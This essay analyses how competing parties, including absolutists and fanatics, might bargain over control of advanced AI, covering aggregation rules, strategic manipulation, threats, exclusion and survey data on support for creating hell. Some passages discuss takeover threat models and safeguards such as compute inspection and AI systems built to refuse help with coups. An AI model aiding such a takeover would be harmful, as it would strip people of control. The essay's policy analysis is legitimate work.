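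The scaled numbers describe how a party would choose between gambles. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) explains the scores using a gamble that gives a party its best outcome with some probability and its worst outcome otherwise. An outcome's score is the probability at which the party would find the gamble exactly as good as that outcome. A moderate would give up partition only for at least a 90% chance of sole control, whereas the absolutist would give it up for a chance of one in 100,000.

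Economists call the practice of adding up scaled ratings relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that only this method satisfies weakened versions of a set of conditions for group decisions. The economist Kenneth Arrow had shown that no method can satisfy all the original conditions. One of them was that a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two. Relative utilitarianism breaks this condition because it measures how strongly someone prefers one option to another by comparing both with her best and worst outcomes.

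Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, derived the same rule from simpler conditions. They explained that a planner who follows these conditions can't give someone less weight for having bad taste, or give someone with unusual preferences extra weight to protect a minority. So the rule doesn't reduce an absolutist's weight because of its creed, or give outvoted moderates extra weight to protect them.

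Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, weights each person's utility by the inverse of the most she could get from all of society's resources. In the example, the absolutist's ratings would be divided by a million and each moderate's by ten, which gives the same totals as scaling. The absolutist would reject the assumption in the title, since it thinks its own dictatorship would be wonderful and everyone else's worthless. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that scaling rests on a moral judgement, since it treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not.

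### How parties could game the scale

A party can't push the score for its own control above 1, but it can lower its score for a compromise, either by understating what the compromise is worth or by overstating what control is worth. Suppose two parties who share a creed value its control of AI at 1 and partition at 0.6, while two moderates value partition at 0.9 and the creed's control at 0. If everyone is honest, partition wins by 3.0 to 2.0. If the two believers pretend that partition is worthless, its total falls to 1.8 and the creed's control wins. The moderates could respond by claiming that partition is perfect, but that would only produce a tie. The believers could do almost as well by rating partition honestly at 0.6 and claiming that control is worth 1,000, because scaling would cut each believer's score for partition to 0.0006.

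In principle, the others could expose the bluff by offering a gamble. Parties that truly see no value in partition should be willing to trade their territory for a one-in-a-thousand chance of total control. But the test works only if the offer is real, and few people would want to risk giving one party control of the world just to expose a bluff.

Parties can also change the result by adding options that nobody would choose. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a grant-maker torn between two moral views, the first counting the welfare of all sentient creatures and the second only that of humans. He can give cash to poor communities (which the views rate at 10 and 10), promote veganism (20 and 0) or eradicate a disease that mostly harms people but also harms some animals (15 and 9). When each view's ratings are rescaled to run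 from 0 to 1 and added with equal weight, the disease project wins with 1.4, against 1.0 for each of the others. A fourth option is then added, injecting rats with random chemicals in the hope of curing migraines (−50 and 0). Both views prefer the disease project to this one, but it stretches the first view's scale so much that the cash project now wins, by 1.86 to 1.83.

The absolutist could use this trick. Suppose it adds to the list of outcomes a catastrophe that it rates at 0 and the moderates rate at −90. The moderates' scales now run from −90 to 10, so each moderate gives the absolutist's control a score of 0.9 and partition a score of 0.99. The absolutist's control wins by a total of 2.8 to 1.98, although the moderates like it no more than before.

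Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest leaving out, when setting the scale, any option that is worse than another for some party and better for nobody. That would remove the catastrophe. But the absolutist could then propose a crueler version of its own rule, which the moderates again rate at −90, and claim to like it very slightly better than the ordinary version. That claimed preference would keep the option on the list, where it would have the same effect on the totals. The parties would therefore need a neutral body to decide which outcomes count. Using every possible outcome would not help, because the list would then always include horrors, and the parties that feared them most would have the least influence over ordinary choices.

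### A fixed number of votes

Votes can also limit a party's influence, because a party can't get more of them by claiming that more is at stake. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) applies this idea to one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to her credence in it. If she gives a sect's theory a 1% chance of being true, it gets one seat in a hundred, however high the stakes are according to that theory. The theory's delegate can trade away votes on other issues to gain influence over the issue the delegate cares about most.

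Newberry and Ord would have the delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In their example, a woman called Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. In her parliament, 40 delegates care only about human welfare, 30 also care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about all animals, and 20 think eating pork is always wrong. Few delegates rank the curry first, but none strongly objects to it. In a lottery, every vote for pork makes pork more likely, so the delegates who oppose it will offer concessions even to a small group. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry.

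An absolutist has no reason to join such a compromise. If it has a third of the seats, it can vote for its own control and have a one-third chance of getting it. The moderates can't win its votes by offering territory, because it values partition only one hundred-thousandth as much as control. Even a sect with 1% of the seats would have a 1% chance of ruling everyone, possibly forever.

Newberry and Ord avoid this outcome by deceiving the delegates, who negotiate in the belief that a lottery will decide. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. This deception is possible because the delegates are imaginary, but real companies and governments would find out how the winner was chosen. They would have to choose between a real lottery, which gives every absolutist a chance of total control, and an ordinary vote, which guarantees total control to an absolutist bloc with over half the seats.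 They could keep total control off the ballot, but then absolutists would have no reason to take part.

They would also have to decide how to divide seats. If each party gets the same number, a movement can gain seats by splitting into several parties. Giving seats in proportion to membership prevents this, but a movement could still gain seats by having more children or winning converts. If people can one day copy themselves as digital minds and each copy has a vote, a rich movement could make enough copies to form a majority.

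Majority votes can also produce cycles. Suppose three equal groups rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of the voters prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. If the parliament votes on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner. Newberry and Ord regard these cycles as a major defect, but also as almost unavoidable if tiny chances of enormous stakes are not to dominate. A single vote on every issue at once would reduce the problem, but nobody could work out how to vote in it.

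### Bargaining from what would happen without a deal

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the vote with a formula that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining. For each possible deal, it takes what each party would gain compared with having no deal, and multiplies the gains together. The deal with the highest product wins. With two parties whose weights are p₁ and p₂, the product is

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

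where u is the value of the deal to a party and d is the value of its fallback, what it would have without a deal. If a party multiplies all its ratings by a million, the product for every deal changes by the same factor and the same deal still wins. So inflating every rating by the same factor is as useless here as it is with scaling.

The formula also favours compromises. Suppose each side has a plan worth 1 to itself and nothing to the other, and a third plan is worth 0.7 to each. If both sides would have nothing without a deal, the formula picks the third plan even when one side has 70% of the weight.

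Parties can do much better by settling several issues together. In another example from the same paper, a woman equally torn between two moral views must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. The first view puts most weight on the money and the second on the killing. If she applies the formula to each question separately, the result is a coin toss both times, which is worth 0 on average to each view. If she decides both together, she can follow each view on the issue it gives more weight, which is worth 9 out of a possible 10 to both.

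The outcome depends heavily on what happens if there is no deal. Suppose the majority's view has 99% of the weight and a sect's has 1%, and the only options are the majority's plan, the sect's plan and lotteries between them. The majority would lose one unit of value if the sect's plan replaced its own, and 1 + L units if there were no deal. The sect thinks the majority's plan is no better than no deal. The formula then gives the sect's plan a chance of 0.01 × (1 + L), capped at 100%. That chance is 10% if L is 9, 50% if L is 49 and 100% if L is 99.

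The sect gains this power because it has nothing to lose if the talks fail. A party that sees anything short of sole control as worthless is in the same position. The sect can't gain here by exaggerating its hopes, but it can win because it doesn't care about disaster.

When the parties are moral theories inside one person's head, nobody can say what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possible fallbacks, including the worst outcome for each theory and a lottery weighted by credence. For real parties, the fallback could be a war, a race to build AI or the victory of whoever is ahead. Suppose two parties have equal weight and value resources linearly. Party A's share of the prize is then

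(1 + d_A − d_B)/2

If neither party would have anything without a deal, each gets half the prize. If A could hold 40% of the prize on its own, it gets 70%. A also gets 70% if it would have nothing without a deal but could make having no deal as bad for B as losing 40% of the prize. A party can therefore gain as much by becoming able to hurt its rival as by becoming able to hold more of the prize on its own.

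The parties could instead base the calculation on an agreed fallback, such as each party going unharmed and keeping what it now owns. That would remove the reward for finding ways to hurt each other. But a party that expected to do better in a real contest would have a reason to reject the result.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that the bargaining approach was worse than a version of expected value with scaled stakes. In the published paper (2024), they call it an open question which is better.

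### Separate domains

All of these rules produce one decision for everyone. The parties could instead each take a share of the resources and decide how to use it. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant find a similar approach intuitively attractive for donors who are unsure about morality, who would split their donations in proportion to their credence in each moral theory. They note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

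A domain limits both what a party can win, since it gets only its own share, and what it can lose. This suits a monastery that wants to worship undisturbed in its valley, but does little for the absolutist in the example, which rates having its own territory at 10 out of 1,000,000.

Domains that start out equal may not stay equal. Forethought points out that people who care as much about the future as the present will tend to save more, and may have more children, so their values could gradually take over without their persuading or conquering anyone. If one domain grows by 2% a year and another by 1%, the first will be about 138 times as large as the second after 500 years. The smaller party might then doubt that its neighbour will keep to the agreement. A cap on growth would prevent this, but someone would have to inspect every domain and enforce the cap.

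The parties would find it harder to ignore what happens inside each other's domains. Letting people leave would protect those who disagree with their rulers, as long as they could find out about the alternatives and had somewhere to go. But Forethought warns that people may be able to design digital minds that never complain about servitude and even enjoy it. A right to leave would not help a mind designed never to want to leave. The other parties would have to decide whether to interfere, and if they did, the domains would no longer be fully separate.

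Forethought suggests that if people bargained now, many could get most of what they wanted from a modest domain. Once they were very rich, their remaining wishes would be mainly linear, meaning that each extra unit of resources would be worth as much to them as the last, and a modest domain would no longer satisfy them. This is a reason to divide resources early, but the parties would then be making a possibly permanent choice before they had learned much about what was worth wanting.

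### Guaranteed minimums

A floor guarantees each party a minimum outcome. It might be a share of resources for each party, or protection for everyone from death and torture, whoever wins. Forethought recommends setting aside a small share of resources for views that are easy to satisfy, because the other parties would give up very little. If 0.1% of the world's resources could satisfy each of 50 such views almost completely, satisfying all of them would take only 5%. The same floor would mean little to a party that values each additional unit of resources as much as the last.

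A generous floor can also make attacks more attractive. A party with linear value holds half the prize and could start an evenly matched war that would destroy 20% of it. If the loser gets nothing, attacking is worth 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 the party already has. But if the others would still give it a quarter of the original prize after it attacked and lost, attacking is worth 0.4 + 0.125 = 0.525. In this example, war is the better choice whenever the floor is above 20% of the original prize.

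A party that attacks the others should lose only its share of political control, and its members should keep an unconditional guarantee of safety and basic needs. The party's leaders would then lose their power, whereas withdrawing the guarantee might also punish millions of people who had no say in the decision to attack.

### Threats

The shared settlement might do more harm than good if it gave parties a reason to threaten each other. Forethought illustrates the difference between trades and threats with Bob, who cares a great deal about cruelty to animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. After a trade, both sides think the world is at least as good as before, but after this threat Bob will probably wish Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

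Threats give an advantage to people who can commit to carrying them out and who don't mind the harm. Forethought suspects that people with the correct moral view may be less likely to make threats. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion, even if nobody carried out a threat.

Making a threat can benefit the person who makes it even if it usually fails. Suppose Alice demands 10% of all resources from Bob and is bound to carry out her threat if he refuses, in which case she would lose 1%. She gains on average as long as he gives in more than one time in eleven. If people like Bob gave in one time in five, people like Alice would gain on average and still carry out four-fifths of their threats.

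Even rare harms of this kind could cancel out much of the good in the future. Suppose a unit of resources spent on harm does 100 times as much bad as a unit used well does good. If 1% of resources go to carrying out threats and the other 99% to good uses, the total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. Some moral views also limit how much good can count but not how much bad can. On those views, extra happiness elsewhere can't make up for the harm once the limit is reached. Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent such threats even if this requires sacrifices, but says it has not studied the problem in depth. Little public writing exists on the subject, partly because explaining how threats work may encourage them.

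A ban on threats would need a way to tell them from ordinary offers. If Alice already planned to build a noisy factory beside Bob's temple and he pays her to move it, that is a trade. If she planned the factory only so that he would pay, it is extortion. The difference is what she would have done if Bob hadn't cared, and she can lie about that. An AI system that could read her plans might detect the lie, but she would have to give it access. Forethought also doubts whether all parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, and whether it would last. Parties that expected to profit from threats would have the most reason to oppose such a system.

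### Why an absolutist would agree

These rules set how everyone else counts an absolutist's claim, but they give the absolutist no reason to accept the count. It believes its own control is 100,000 times as valuable as a partition, so by its own ratings it should accept a secure partition only if its chance of winning sole control some other way is below one in 100,000. A party with an army or a leading AI company would usually have a better chance than that.

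A developer might avoid the need for consent by building the rule into an AI. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues for something like this. (CEV stands for Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.) The post says that an AI serving everyone should put each person's preferences on a common scale and add them up, because any alternative can lead it to a choice that is bad for everyone. The post relies on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under the theorem, the AI must maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities if it respects unanimous preferences and if its choices and each person's are consistent in the way expected utility theory requires.

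But Börgers and Choo point out that the theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. The absolutist could accept every step and still insist that its own weight should be a million times larger. The developer would have to choose the weights, imposing its own view of fairness on everyone who disagreed.

An absolutist has some reasons to want limits on claims. If the parties counted raw totals, a rival with a different creed could outbid it by claiming a stake of 2,000,000. With scaling, neither rival's claim would reduce the other's, and two moderates could still secure a partition, which the absolutist prefers to its rival's rule. The absolutist should therefore prefer scaling to raw totals, but it might still prefer a contest to both.

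A ban on threats may be the most attractive part of the deal, particularly for a party with one sacred place. A party that would give up anything to protect a shrine is easy to extort, since anyone who can credibly threaten the shrine can demand everything else the party owns. Such a party might agree to limit its claims and make no threats of its own in return for reliable protection. The absolutist in the example has no shrine to protect and cares only about control, so it would gain much less from the ban.

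The remaining inducement is a real chance of winning total control. The absolutist would value a lottery that gave it a one-third chance of this far more than any territory. But the same lottery would give the two moderates a one-third chance of losing everything, to satisfy a party that refused to compromise.

Enforcement is difficult for the same reason as consent. If the absolutist agreed to a partition and later had a chance to seize control, the risk of losing its territory would hardly deter it. Even if the others added a penalty that it rated at −1,000, compared with 10 for partition, it should still attack if it had more than about a one-in-1,000 chance of success. Threatening whatever it holds sacred might deter it more, but the ban on threats would forbid that. The others would instead have to make a takeover almost impossible, for example by inspecting computing facilities and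 preventing any party from secretly building more powerful AI. If they could do this reliably, they would no longer need the absolutist's consent, though they would still have to decide what to leave it.

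## The view that some parties should be kept out of the bargain

If most parties could enforce a settlement over AI even if others rejected it, they could also leave those others out. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues for keeping at least fanatics from gaining much influence over it.

Althaus and co-authors doubt that two reasons for including everyone in the long reflection, a period in which humanity would deliberate at length about how to use AI before doing anything irreversible, apply to fanatics. The first reason is that if people bring many viewpoints, they are more likely to discover the moral truth, if there is one, or to settle on principles that survive criticism from many sides. But someone who wants to lock in her present values and silence dissent doesn't help others find the truth. The second reason is that if only a few people work out the best view, they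 can still trade with the rest and get much of what they want. But someone who regards compromise as betrayal won't trade.

A simple voting model shows how much a closed-minded bloc could matter. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no moral question, and each has an independent 55% chance of being right. The majority is then right about 84% of the time. Now add 12 people who always vote according to a shared creed, whatever arguments they hear. The majority is right only about 42% of the time if the creed is wrong on this question, and 99% of the time if it is right. The bloc improves the group's judgement only if its creed is right on at least three questions in four.

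So people can object to giving the bloc votes without claiming to know that its creed is false. But that objection is no reason to stop its members from speaking, since the other 101 may learn from a good argument even if the person making it will never change her mind.

The case for exclusion is stronger when a party wants others to suffer. An earlier forum post, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, compares such parties with selfish ones. Suppose the cheapest way to train AI systems made the systems suffer. A purely selfish company might switch to a slightly less efficient method if people who cared about the systems paid it to. A party that considered the suffering good in itself would be much harder to pay off.

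Althaus and co-authors worry most about punishment. Orthodox Christianity and Islam leave hell to God, but a ruler with very advanced AI might decide to build one. A minority of the people the authors surveyed said they would want that if hell didn't exist. Even a ruler who controlled only 1% of the reachable universe could cause suffering on an enormous scale.

### No seat, no veto, or no right to certain outcomes

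"Keeping a party out" can mean several things. The others can refuse it a seat, so that it takes no part in the talks or in later decisions. They can give it a seat and a vote but no veto. Or they can give it the same powers as everyone else, in a settlement that rules out some outcomes in advance. Althaus and co-authors themselves note that participation isn't all-or-nothing, and that a system of government could hear many voices while still limiting what anyone may do.

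The complaint that fanatics would block deals among everyone else is a reason to deny them a veto. Suppose 20 parties must all approve a proposal, and each independently has a 5% chance of rejecting it. The proposal passes about 36% of the time. If a 21st party rejects everything, no proposal passes. But if approval by any 16 of the 21 is enough, the proposal passes more than 99% of the time, even though the objector still has a vote.

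The parliament of Poland and Lithuania had this problem from the middle of the seventeenth century. A single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, and foreign powers bribed deputies to do so. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any laws.

But a veto also protects minorities, as it did the German Protestants after 1648. A party that loses its veto will need another guarantee for the things it can't give up, such as freedom to worship.

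The fear that a party would torture people inside its own share is a reason to ban torture for everyone, which doesn't require anyone to decide who is a fanatic. Germany's 1949 constitution works this way. A party can campaign against democracy or the protection of human dignity and win seats, but no majority, however large, may amend the constitution to abolish either.

Keeping a party out of the talks entirely is the hardest option to justify, and it makes most sense when the party's participation would itself be dangerous. For example, the talks might give each party access to the others' most powerful AI systems, which a hostile party could use to prepare a takeover. A people also has good reason not to negotiate with a party that has vowed to exterminate it.

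| Reason for keeping a party out | Mildest exclusion that deals with it | What the others still have to provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It rejects every compromise | No veto | Protection for minorities that lose votes |
| It votes as a bloc that no argument can move | A voice, but few or no votes | Some way to earn votes back |
| It would torture or kill within its own share | Forbidden outcomes | Inspection of every party's territory |
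| It would use the talks to prepare an attack | No seat | A defence against the attack it may make anyway |

### A charter that fanatics could not exploit

Althaus and co-authors think that most plans for governing a world with very advanced AI are vulnerable to fanatics. If each party rules its own domain, fanatics have unchecked power inside theirs. Collective votes seem safer because fanatics will probably remain a minority, but fanatics could still trade their votes for harmful concessions or gain respectability from taking part. Requiring very large majorities might prevent such concessions, but it would also let small groups block outcomes that most other people thought extremely good. The long reflection can't be relied on to solve the problem, because part of the problem is who should take part in that reflection.

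Their main suggestion is a founding charter they call an "intergalactic constitution". They think its most important provision would probably be a ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. They compare this to human rights law, which the International Criminal Court and other bodies already enforce, though very imperfectly. The charter would also protect fanatics from acts that fanatics find extremely bad. For example, other people could not burn holy books without a very strong reason. They leave the details, and how to enforce the charter across galaxies, to future work.

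People of many creeds could accept a ban on extreme suffering, including those who believe in hell but leave it to God. It is less clear what the ban would cover. A farmer who keeps animals in pain to produce cheap meat doesn't want them to suffer. If the ban covers him, a large part of the world's population supports something the charter forbids. If it doesn't, a company could make digital minds suffer for profit and say that it didn't want them to suffer either.

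The rule about holy books is riskier, because it gives parties a reason to declare that ordinary behaviour is unbearable to them. A sect that considers music an abomination could ask for the charter to forbid it everywhere. The rule would therefore need to limit how much weight a party's horror can carry.

The essay's more immediate proposals would take effect before anyone wrote a charter. Governments could restrict exports of advanced chips, and AI companies could guard their models better against theft, to make it harder for fanatical regimes to build or steal powerful AI. The essay acknowledges that export controls are controversial, partly because they may increase international tension.

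### How democracies treat their enemies

Democracies faced a version of this problem in the 1930s. Karl Loewenstein, a constitutional lawyer who had left Germany after the Nazis took power, argued in 1937 that fascists were using democratic freedoms to destroy democracy. He saw fascism as more a technique for taking power than a set of ideas, so he thought democracies could not defeat it by argument alone. He wanted them to become "militant" and restrict their enemies' political rights before it was too late. He noted that several European states had already banned party militias and political uniforms.

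Karl Popper was more cautious. In a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he wrote that unlimited tolerance would end tolerance, because the intolerant would destroy the tolerant. But he thought it would be very unwise to suppress intolerant philosophies as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. He claimed a right to use force as a last resort, because their followers might refuse to listen to argument and answer it with fists or pistols.

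John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, agreed that an intolerant sect can't complain when others restrict its freedom, since it would do the same to them. But he argued that this alone doesn't give others the right to restrict it. They may do so only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that the sect threatens their own security or free institutions. In *Political Liberalism* he wrote that societies will probably always include doctrines that reject democratic freedoms, and must contain them "like war and disease". The University of York's project *Like War and Disease* is named after that phrase. In it, the political theorists Gabriele Badano and Alasia Nuti ask whether liberal democracies can defend themselves without violating their own values.

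German law applies this idea by letting the Constitutional Court ban a party that seeks to abolish the free democratic order. In 2017 the court found the aims of the far-right NPD unconstitutional but refused to ban it because it saw no sign that the party could achieve them. In 2024 the court cut off state funding for the party, now called Die Heimat, for six years. Baldini notes in *Understanding the illiberal challenge in Europe* that militant democracy is still debated in German politics.

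The court's test works less well for AI. It lets people tolerate a hostile party until that party has some prospect of success, which in politics usually takes years of winning votes. A small group that stole a very powerful AI system might become dangerous in days. The other parties would have to choose between restricting groups that are still harmless and acting too late.

People could lose political power without losing their other rights. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong argued in 2004 that people who reject the basic values of a free society still have the ordinary rights of citizens, but that these rights do not protect attempts to undermine those values. In the 3:16 AM interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he says that neo-Nazis have no protected right to march in the streets claiming that other citizens lack equal standing. He compares such a march to stealing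 people's property on the grounds that their interests don't matter. On this view, a neo-Nazi whom the police stop from marching would still be entitled to a fair trial and medical care.

In *Politicizing political liberalism*, Badano and Nuti (2024) assign duties to nonstate actors as well as governments. Their *Public Reason, Partisanship and the Containment of the Populist Radical Right* (2021) examines what political parties and their supporters should do when liberal democratic ideas are losing ground. They have also defended a "duty of pressure", which requires ordinary citizens to challenge illiberal views among people they know. If a church's members challenged the extremists among them, others might not have to exclude the church.

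A settlement over AI could still guarantee an excluded party's members the same minimum as everyone else and protect their freedom to worship. AI systems could also give their welfare equal weight. The law similarly protects children's interests even though children cannot vote.

An excluded actor would also need a way to rejoin the bargain. Supporters of a banned political party can join another party and try again at the next election. If a settlement fixed AI's values permanently, an actor excluded from the negotiations might never get a second chance. Temporary exclusion, like the six-year loss of funding in Germany, would be easier to defend, but only if the others postponed any permanent decisions until the exclusion ended.

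### Why include everyone

The simplest reason to include everyone is that people are more likely to agree to it. Althaus and co-authors call equal representation for all living humans a natural Schelling point, an option people can settle on because it stands out. Any narrower rule would start an argument about where to draw the line. By their very rough estimate, a rule that excluded all ideological fanatics would shut out at least 500 million people.

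Another reason Yudkowsky based his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, on the whole of humanity was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's original design. If its programmers counted only their own group's wishes, every other group would have a reason to stop them or to build its own AI first. He also suggested that terrorists wise enough to build such an AI safely might be wise enough to include the whole world. Althaus and co-authors reply that terrorists could steal the technology without acquiring that wisdom.

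Avoiding a fight can be very valuable even when the excluded party is weak. Suppose a regime has a 5% chance of winning a war for control of AI, the war would destroy 20% of the prize, and everyone's value is linear in resources. The regime can expect 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% of the prize from fighting. It should therefore fight if the others give it nothing and it has nothing else to lose, but accept if they give it slightly more than 4%. The others would then keep almost 96%, compared with an expected 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% from a war.

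The others should prefer this deal even if the regime would use all its resources to do harm. Suppose it does *h* units of harm with each unit of resources it controls. With a 4% share, it does 0.04*h*. In a war, it has a 5% chance of controlling the 80% left afterward, so the expected harm is also 0.04*h*. The deal therefore leaves the others better off by about 20% of the prize, however large *h* is.

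The other parties could do better still by offering the regime a larger share on condition that it does no harm. If this condition makes each unit of resources worth half as much to the regime, it will want 8% of the prize instead of 4%. The others would keep 92%, and the regime would harm no one. But if harm is all the regime wants, no share will satisfy it under that condition, and the others can only deter or defeat it.

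This calculation assumes that the regime will keep its word, can't use its share to prepare for a later war, and really has a 5% chance of winning. If the others can reduce that chance to almost nothing without provoking an attack, for example by controlling the supply of chips, they lose little by excluding the regime. But trying to disarm a regime that can still fight might start the war they hoped to avoid.

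In a brief aside, Althaus and co-authors similarly warn against disempowering fanatics completely "at all cost", because such absolutism would itself risk conflict. They add that many fanatics can reform and that nobody should demonise them as irredeemably evil.

### Who decides who is a fanatic

People have often excluded others because of how they expected those people's beliefs to affect their behavior. Few people today would refuse to sign a contract with an atheist, but John Locke, who defended toleration for most Christians, denied it to atheists because he thought promises and oaths could not bind someone who did not believe in God.

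People can also apply modern labels carelessly. In *I Was Gonna Fight Fascism…*, Mondon (2024) calls "illiberalism" a buzzword that is now applied to very different kinds of politics. "Fanatic" could become just as vague, and it would do more damage if it were used to exclude a party from a permanent settlement.

Several readers of Althaus and co-authors' essay thought it had looked for fanaticism in too few places. An Indonesian doctoral student in sociology argued that confident, apparently rational worldviews can be as dangerous as open zealotry. The student cited Indonesia's anti-communist purge of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people and which the United States supported with encouragement and intelligence. Althaus and co-authors replied that a fanatical form of anti-communism was to blame, and that classical liberalism gives people the means to condemn the killings.

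Another commenter said that communism probably also gives people the means to condemn most communist crimes. A third asked whether the authors were excusing liberalism by treating its failures as departures from it. The authors answered that liberal governments commit atrocities by breaking their own rules, often in secret, and that courts, elections and a free press can later expose and correct them. They contrasted this with a one-party state, which follows its own doctrine when it crushes its opponents.

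The difference is real, but the American documents came out far too late to help the people who died in Indonesia. If a liberal coalition made a mistake of that size while permanently fixing AI's values, a free press might expose it too late for anyone to correct it.

Another reader worried about longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is one of the most important things people can do. A dogmatic longtermist could decide that a virtually infinite future justifies any means now. The authors agreed, and pointed to a footnote where they say that effective altruism, a movement many longtermists belong to, might itself become fanatical. They favour classical liberalism partly because it has a longer record and more concrete rules, such as the separation of powers. But longtermists have written many of the proposals for governing advanced AI, so they would be judging their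 own side if they decided who counted as a fanatic.

The parties that decide whom to exclude may also gain from the exclusion. If ten parties have equal shares and nine of them expel the tenth, each of the nine goes from 10% to about 11%. They could remove this incentive by keeping the expelled party's share in reserve until that party returned, though they would still gain from having one fewer opponent.

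Even honest judges would make many mistakes. Suppose 10 out of 100 parties are fanatical, and a test flags 80% of them but also 10% of the others. It would flag eight parties that are fanatical and nine that are not. No test nearly this accurate seems to exist. Althaus and co-authors considered screening AI company staff and government officials for fanatical and malevolent traits. They concluded that existing tests for malevolence are almost useless, that better ones would probably take too long to develop, and that most companies and governments would not use them anyway.

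### Judging conduct instead of creed

In a related case in 1995, the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to nine that Germany had violated a schoolteacher's freedom of expression and association by dismissing her for being an active member of the German Communist Party. Nobody had criticised the teaching of the woman, Dorothea Vogt, and there was no evidence that she had tried to indoctrinate her pupils.

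A settlement over AI could follow the same principle and judge parties by what they do. To keep its full powers, a party might have to renounce force against the others, open its computing facilities to inspection, let its members leave and honour its existing agreements. A monastery certain of its creed could meet these conditions, but a general with no creed who had broken several treaties could not.

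Such a test would also catch dangerous parties that are not fanatical. One reader of the essay objected that a wand for removing fanaticism might stop the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan, since the Mongols conquered without seeing their enemies as evil. The authors replied that pure conquerors are more open to compromise and have no reason to want anyone to suffer forever. Conquerors may therefore be less frightening, but they still give other parties a reason to insist on inspections.

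A patient party could pass the test until it was strong enough to ignore it. After his attempted coup failed in 1923, Hitler decided that the Nazis would have to "hold our noses" and enter parliament. They would still have failed a strict test because of their street violence, but a more disciplined party could have avoided such violence. The other parties should therefore also consider what a party says it will do. Hitler set out much of his programme in *Mein Kampf* years before he took power. A declared plan to conquer or kill people is evidence about future conduct, whereas a belief that unbelievers will go to hell usually isn't.

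Strict tests would also exclude many of the governments that a settlement most needs. Russia has invaded Ukraine. During the Cold War, the United States backed coups against elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile. If a record like that disqualified a government, the remaining parties might be too weak to enforce the settlement. If it disqualified only weak governments, they would reasonably conclude that they had been excluded for lacking power.

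A new AI company or a newly formed movement may have almost no record to judge. Its first serious offence could be a successful takeover, after which nobody could punish it. To prevent that, the parties would need limits that apply before anyone breaks the rules. Althaus and co-authors favour Forethought's recommendation that developers design AI systems to refuse to help with coups. If the systems reliably refused everyone, including their developers, this would restrain a liberal government as well as a theocracy, and the parties would not first have to agree on which of them was fanatical.

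## How common and how firm absolute commitments are

How hard it is to share control of AI depends partly on how many people would refuse any share they were offered, and on whether people who say they would never compromise mean it. Researchers have approached the first question mainly through surveys about punishment and religion, and the second through experiments on peace deals and personal beliefs.

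### Support for creating hell

For *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia about extreme punishment. One question was whether, if hell did not exist, people should create it so that everyone evil would suffer terribly forever. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, and the authors counted 5 or more as agreement.

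Participants counted as wanting to create hell only if they also chose "forever" from a list of how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves such pain forever. By this measure, 11–14% of participants in the United States, Britain and Pakistan wanted to create hell, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The survey also included two similar statements, that the world should have a system for causing endless pain and that the participant would personally create one. For these, the figures were slightly lower, at 7–11% in the first three countries and 16–24% in the other three.

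All of these percentages come from the 1,084 people who remained after the authors excluded nearly two-thirds of the sample. The authors dropped anyone who failed either of two attention checks, did not claim to have answered with complete honesty, or gave no valid age. They also dropped anyone whose figures for the proportion of humanity that deserves an extremely happy life and the proportion that deserves endless pain added up to more than 110%. Stricter tests left 748 people, and the results were similar, though somewhat less punitive.

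The exclusions were heaviest in Pakistan, where only 13% of participants passed. About 51% of the Pakistani sample agreed that people should create hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. Some of the others may have answered carelessly, but a person who thinks that one human in a thousand deserves hell would also fail the third condition despite answering consistently.

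Someone who clicked at random could also meet all three conditions. If the list of durations had ten options, this would happen about 4% of the time (3/7 × 1/10 × 0.99). The attention checks should have removed most such people, but probably not all.

Althaus and co-authors warn that the questions were abstract and that paid participants in a hurry may have treated them as a chance to condemn evil people. They add that translation may have changed the meaning of some questions and that the samples weren't representative. On one recruitment website, 39% of the American participants were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% on another, which was much closer to the national figure. The authors hope that few people would act on their answers, but they point out that a very powerful AI could make acting on a preference as easy as answering a survey.

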